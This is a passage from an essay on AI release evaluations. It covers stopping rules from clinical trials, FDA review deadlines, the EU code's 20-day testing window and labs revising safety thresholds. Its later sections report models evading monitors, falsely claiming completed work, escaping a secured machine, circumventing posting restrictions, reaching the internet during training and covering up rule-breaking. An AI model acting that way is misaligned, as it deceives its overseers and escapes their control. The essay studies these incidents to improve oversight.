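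Evidence from corporate fraud suggests that legal protection for whistleblowers often isn't enough. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower reported being fired, quitting under duress or seeing their job change significantly. Employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, but the gap suggests that rewards encourage people to come forward.

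SB 53 offers no reward. It also protects only employees, so the METR staff working in Anthropic's offices would probably have to rely on their contract.

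## Procedures that fix the time and the criteria in advance

An evaluator with legal protection and an attentive board still has to argue, days before a launch, that a doubtful result justifies a delay. Much of that argument could happen months earlier. If a company decides beforehand how long testing will last and which results will stop a release, the evaluator only has to report when one occurs. Clinical trials have worked roughly this way for decades. AI developers have similar rules, but they have sometimes changed them within days of a release.

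### Settling the argument before the score arrives

A rule is easier to agree on before a test because nobody knows yet whose plans it will upset. In the earlier hacking example, a model solved 31 of 50 tasks when the line was 60 per cent, and two honest corrections could move the score to 27 or 37. Suppose the company had decided beforehand to rule out the danger only if the score was too low to be plausible for a model with a true success rate of 60 per cent. Such a model would solve 23 or fewer tasks about 3 per cent of the time and 24 or fewer about 6 per cent of the time, so a 5 per cent standard puts the cut-off at 23. The scores of 27, 31 and 37 are all above the cut-off, so the evaluators could still disagree about the corrections without affecting the launch.

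The drawback of this protection is that a model with a true success rate of 50 per cent, which is safely under the threshold, would still fail to get a rule-out about two times in three. The company would then have to test it on more tasks or add safeguards that the model didn't need.

Rules like this can fail in several ways. The company can rewrite the rule when it becomes inconvenient. The rule may not cover what happens, for example if a model does something alarming that no test was designed to detect. People can also follow the rule's wording in a way that defeats its purpose. If the rule doesn't say how many times the evaluators may run the test, they could run it five times and keep the lowest score. A model right on the 60 per cent line would then have about a 15 per cent chance of a rule-out instead of 3 per cent.

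### Five looks at a clinical trial

Medical researchers faced the problem of repeated tests long ago. Many large trials have a data monitoring committee, a small group of outside doctors and statisticians who look at the results while the trial is running. The people treating the patients usually don't see these results. The committee can recommend stopping the trial early if the treatment is clearly helping or harming people.

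Testing a trial's results repeatedly raises the risk of a false positive. If a treatment does nothing, a single test at the usual 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing an effect. With five tests spread evenly through the trial, the chance that at least one will do so is about 14 per cent.

The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a solution in 1979. Let z be the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error. A single test at the 5 per cent level requires a z of 1.96 in either direction. With five equally spaced looks, the O'Brien–Fleming rule stops the trial at look k only if z is beyond 2.04 × √(5/k).

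| Look | Share of the data | z needed to stop | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The chance of a false positive across the whole trial stays at 5 per cent. The formula sets a fixed limit on a running total. If each fifth of the data contributes an independent score with a standard deviation of 1, the total after k fifths is z√k, and the rule stops the trial when that total passes 4.56 in either direction. The total will rarely reach that limit after only one fifth of the data.

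Suppose z is 2.5 at the second look. The trial continues because the rule requires 3.23 to stop, even though 2.5 would be impressive on its own (p = 0.012) and everyone involved would probably like the drug to work. If z is 2.7 at the third look, the trial can stop. With this rule, a trial needs at most about 3 per cent more patients than one with a single test at the end.

The Coronary Drug Project, an American trial that began in the 1960s, shows why early results should have to meet a stricter threshold. Several times in the first 30 months, the death rate was lower among patients taking the cholesterol drug clofibrate than among those taking placebo, and the difference was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The committee let the trial continue, and by the end the two death rates were almost the same.

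Committees treat such boundaries as guidelines. They also consider side effects, results from other trials and whether a finding makes medical sense. They are especially willing to depart from a symmetrical boundary when a treatment seems to be killing people. In 2008, researchers in ACCORD, a diabetes trial, ended the intensive blood-sugar treatment 17 months early, after 257 deaths in the intensive group and 203 in the standard group. The p-value was 0.04, which wouldn't have crossed any of the first four lines in the table. Requiring stronger proof of benefit than of harm is reasonable, and an AI developer could write the same asymmetry into its release criteria.

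Stopping a trial when its results are at a high point tends to exaggerate the effect, even when a stopping rule allows it. Dirk Bassler and colleagues (2010) compared trials that had stopped early for benefit with completed trials of the same questions. The trials that stopped early reported larger benefits, whether or not they had used a formal stopping rule. Their relative risks averaged 0.71 times those in the completed trials.

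Trials also have advantages over AI evaluations. They usually have one main outcome, such as death, and the committee has little to gain from a favourable result. A count of solved hacking tasks can similarly serve as the main outcome of an AI evaluation. Criteria for an alignment assessment are harder to fix in advance, because the most worrying finding may be a kind of behaviour that nobody thought to list.

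### Minimum targets

In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared several ways of reducing escalation of commitment. Students made marketing decisions for a brewery, learned that the product they had backed was doing badly, and then decided how much more to spend on it. They committed less to the failing product when the exercise had included minimum targets that, if missed, would lead to a change of policy. Making failure less threatening to the students also helped, as did judging them on how they reached the decision instead of how it turned out.

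The finding is relevant to a developer choosing criteria for a release, but it comes from one laboratory experiment in which nobody's job was at risk. The experiment used sales figures, which leave less room for argument than transcripts do, and the students couldn't quietly lower the target, as a company can.

Judging people on their reasoning may be more useful for results that no target covers. An evaluator who recommends a delay and turns out to be wrong will be less afraid to make the next recommendation if managers ask only whether the first one was sensible given the evidence. Managers would find this hard to do consistently, given how highly NASA staff rated a manager who had merely been lucky.

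### Two more months for drug reviewers

Fixing the criteria doesn't help people who run out of time to apply them. In 2012, four years after the dispute began over drugs approved near their deadlines, Congress renewed the system of fees and review goals at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) but changed the schedule. For new kinds of drugs, the review period would start 60 days after the company applied, once the agency had decided whether the application was complete enough to review. A standard review could therefore take 12 months from submission instead of 10, and a priority review eight instead of six. This restored the 12-month limit for standard reviews that Congress had cut in 1997.

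The reform also scheduled times for a company to meet the agency before applying, hear about problems halfway through the process and meet reviewers again late in the process, while it could still respond. This should help with the CAPS problem, because people seem more willing to raise a defect that someone can still fix.

The FDA hired a consultancy, Eastern Research Group, to evaluate the new system independently. Its final report, in 2016, found that more applications won approval in the first round of review than under the old system. Reviewers and companies may have used the time to resolve problems that would previously have forced a second round. But the same law created a "breakthrough" category for promising drugs, which also gave companies closer guidance, so the schedule may not explain the whole increase.

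The evaluation mainly covered communication and efficiency and didn't test whether the drugs were safer. A higher approval rate could mean that companies fixed more faults or that reviewers overlooked more of them. The reform moved the deadline but didn't abolish it, so it can't show what reviewers would do without one.

### Spreading approvals out

Cohen, Gurun and Li, who found that drug approvals surge in December, suggested two remedies. Regulators could be required to spread approvals more evenly over the year, or they could put some drugs approved in busy periods into a "holding tank", where reviewers would look at them again before giving final permission. No regulator appears to have tried either.

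Spreading approvals out could backfire if it turned into a monthly quota, because reviewers would then face a smaller version of the December rush at the end of every month. Cohen and colleagues found that regulators approve especially many drugs in December when they have approved few earlier in the year, which suggests that an annual total is already influencing them. The proposal makes more sense as a weekly limit on the number of decisions each team may make.

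A second review seems easier to adapt to AI, since a developer could automatically send any rule-out from the last ten days before a launch to a team that wasn't rushed. In the signal detection example, evaluators with half the tests and a high penalty for delay caught 55 per cent of dangerous models and flagged 10 per cent of safe ones. A second team with all the tests and a low penalty for delay would catch 92 per cent and flag 27 per cent. If the teams' errors were independent and either team could stop a launch, together they would catch 96 per cent of dangerous models but also stop 34 per cent of safe ones. In practice their errors would overlap, because a flaw in a shared test would mislead both teams. The second team would also need permission to work past the planned launch date, or it would soon be as rushed as the first.

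### Twenty business days in Europe

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to comply with parts of the AI Act. Appendix 3.4, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for enough time to design, debug, run and analyse an evaluation, and says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. That is four weeks, longer than any of the disclosed access windows for outside evaluators described earlier. miclchen points to another 2025 document, the AEF-1 standard, which says evaluators often need at least 20 business days for substantially new systems.

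The 20 days are an example, not a minimum. They cover designing the tests as well as running them, so a team might spend three weeks preparing on an old snapshot and three days with the model that the company will release. The appendix doesn't specify how much of the time has to come after the release candidate is ready. Apollo Research's three days with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 therefore don't prove a breach, particularly as other people were testing the model too.

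The code requires outside evaluators to have adequate time, but a developer can go without them in two situations. The first is when it searched early and found no one qualified, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty. The second is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the older one on quick benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and there must be no other known reason to think it more dangerous.

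This exemption is sensible, since a month of testing would be wasted on a model that barely differs from the last. It also shifts the time pressure to the earlier decision about whether an increase is minor, because a company short of time has a reason to conclude that it is. If the company compares each model with the one before, a series of minor increases could add up to a large one.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to satisfy the law in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused. The European Commission's powers to enforce the law took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

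The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). No public case seems to have depended on the 20 days so far.

The Commission also has to find out about problems in time. According to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. The Commission now has a confidential channel for whistleblowers. It would be more useful against rushed testing if evaluators knew that the 20 days were a requirement, because they could then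 report that the requirement had been broken, rather than only a concern that testing was rushed.

### Thresholds that changed close to a release

Capability thresholds are the AI industry's main attempt to fix criteria in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, bars the company from deploying a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development. AI companies write these rules themselves and have changed them at awkward times.

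OpenAI published the second version of its framework on 15 April 2025 and released the models o3 and o4-mini the next day. The new version no longer tracked persuasion as a risk category. It also said that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

On 14 May, Anthropic narrowed its higher security standard to cover fewer of the insiders who might try to steal a model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, publicly criticised the timing.

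Anthropic also revised its AI research threshold between releasing Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and publishing the system card for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The old threshold, which Opus 4.6 had come uncomfortably close to, was about replacing an entry-level researcher. The new one was about compressing two years of progress into one.

None of these cases shows that a company changed a rule to get a model out. A company that releases models frequently will sometimes revise a policy near a release by coincidence. If a developer launched a model every 60 days and revised its policy on a random date, there would be about a 13 per cent chance that the revision fell in the eight days before a launch. Work on a new model can also expose real faults in an old rule. The entry-level researcher was arguably a poor standard, since a model could speed up research enormously without being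 able to do every part of one person's job.

OpenAI's most recent revision of its framework seems to have made it stricter. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for hacking. The company said it was rewriting its framework because the old one no longer fitted its systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It went on to classify Astra as Critical, so the revision did not define the problem away before the September launch.

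The same episode shows that a rule can leave out the case that matters. OpenAI had a monitoring system but wasn't running it on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what that model could do. The new rule covers reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. That threshold is clearer, but someone still has to judge how capable a model is before deciding whether to monitor it.

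Under the EU's code, a company must record how and why it changed its safety framework. It must also have a framework in place at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, though the code sets no waiting period for later changes. With little extra work, a developer could go further by judging the next model under both the old rule and the new one and publishing both results. Readers could then see whether the release depended on the revision.

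### Twenty-four hours before staff use

A company can also test a model earlier, when it has promised customers less. Until 2026, Anthropic let staff use a new snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview looked capable enough to do damage inside the company, so Anthropic reviewed it for 24 hours before allowing it in internal tools where models act on their own, such as Claude Code.

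A team from alignment, interpretability and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They replayed a week of real staff requests, checked whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities, and tried to persuade it to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys. Research leaders reviewed a single recommendation based on the results before giving staff wider access.

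The reviewers found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals. The model refused to steal weights or keys, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing secret side-tasks without alerting a monitor. It also sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it hadn't, or submitted mathematical proofs that it knew were wrong. The team recommended going ahead.

The most worrying behaviour appeared afterwards, when staff were using the model. A simulated user asked one early version to escape from a secured computer. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Another was told to stop one test job but shut down everyone's similar jobs. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions, and admitted that it hadn't known how risky those versions were when it first let staff use them.

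Anthropic later identified several reasons the review had missed this. Its automated tester was poor at imitating very long sessions, where the trouble occurred. Because only a few people had access, the review covered a narrower range of situations. The 24-hour limit also encouraged everyone to concentrate on the most blatant failures, as the hurried auditors had done.

Some of the behaviour was also too rare for a short review. Early versions broke a rule and tried to cover it up in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Even at that rate, reviewers would need about 300,000 interactions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example. With 10,000, the chance would be about 10 per cent. Anthropic still thought the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it. It will rehearse on earlier snapshots so that broken tests don't use up the day.

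*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) argues that tests before deployment are still necessary but can't be the main means of control. Verma and Tkeshelashvili would rely more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use and requiring permission to continue. The evidence from Mythos Preview supports this view, although live monitoring finds some problems only after they happen.

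### Reviews between research, staff use and release

OpenAI has made earlier checks routine. Under its current system, which it described on 18 November 2026, a model needs one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. During research, the model works in isolation. Once staff can use it for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, so OpenAI first tests whether the model tends to evade restrictions and whether its behaviour is easy to monitor. Before public release, the company runs further tests and looks again at the alerts raised during staff use.

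An earlier check still has a deadline, because staff are waiting for the new model and a research team may need it to start its next project. But a mistake does much less harm at this stage. Staff can go back to the old model for a week without the company having to apologise to customers, and in the signal detection example, evaluators acted on weaker evidence when a false alarm did less harm.

OpenAI's experience with a long-running model in the first half of 2026 fits this. Staff had told the model to post the results of an experiment only on Slack. It spent an hour looking for a hole in its restrictions, found one and published the results on a public website. After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused staff access, built new tests from the failures and replayed some of the earlier situations with stronger safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour,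 and OpenAI judged what they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. But OpenAI's account gives no pass mark for the replay, so the decision to resume was less bound by rules than it might have been.

Early approval can also make it harder to object later. A model that reaches the review for public release has already passed the review for staff use, so an evaluator who objects may have to explain why colleagues were wrong to approve it. OpenAI's re-examination of the alerts from staff use is a partial safeguard, because it gives the later reviewers new evidence to consider alongside the earlier approval.

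Some of OpenAI's proposals for training put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI wants developers to produce safety documents for large training runs. Several senior managers would review these documents, and each manager could veto the run, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news article *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026). The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time.

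Letting any one manager veto a run would make the process much stricter. If three managers judged independently and each had a 70 per cent chance of objecting to a dangerous run, at least one would object 97 per cent of the time, and a majority would object 78 per cent of the time. If each also objected to 10 per cent of safe runs, individual vetoes would stop 27 per cent of them, while a majority rule would stop 3 per cent. Managers who have all read the same reassuring summary won't judge independently, so the real gain would be smaller.

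The automatic pause has a gap, as an incident on 20 September shows. A model in training used a flaw in its network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If starting to investigate counts as acknowledging an alert, the proposed rule would not have stopped the run any sooner. OpenAI now has a better rule for this particular failure, which stops the run automatically when monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

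### The price of waiting

Every fixed period delays some good models along with the bad ones. In the earlier sunk-cost example, a month's delay cost $40 million and was worthwhile if the chance of danger was above 5 per cent. For a model with a 1 per cent chance, the month would prevent an average of $8 million of harm, so the company would lose an average of $32 million on each such model it delayed. The public loses too, because patients wait longer for a drug and users of an AI model keep an older version that may have worse safeguards. This is a good reason to exempt low-risk models, provided that somebody decides which ones qualify before the launch date is close.

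A fixed evaluation period can also create its own deadline pressure. Evaluators who have 20 days will plan to finish on the twentieth, and a strange transcript on the nineteenth will be about as unwelcome as it would have been with a launch date approaching. Drug regulation partly addresses this problem by letting the FDA extend its deadline by three months if a company submits a major addition to its application during the review. An AI developer could likewise agree beforehand that any unresolved warning sign adds five working days, so that the evaluator who finds it doesn't have to ask for more time.

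The five looks in the O'Brien–Fleming rule come after set amounts of data, not on set dates. Many trials end only after a planned number of deaths or heart attacks, however long that takes. A developer could define the end of testing similarly, by the number of tasks completed, transcripts read and warning signs explained. A hurried team could still read the transcripts carelessly, but if testing ran late, the company would have to skip a listed step to launch on time, and leave a record that it had.
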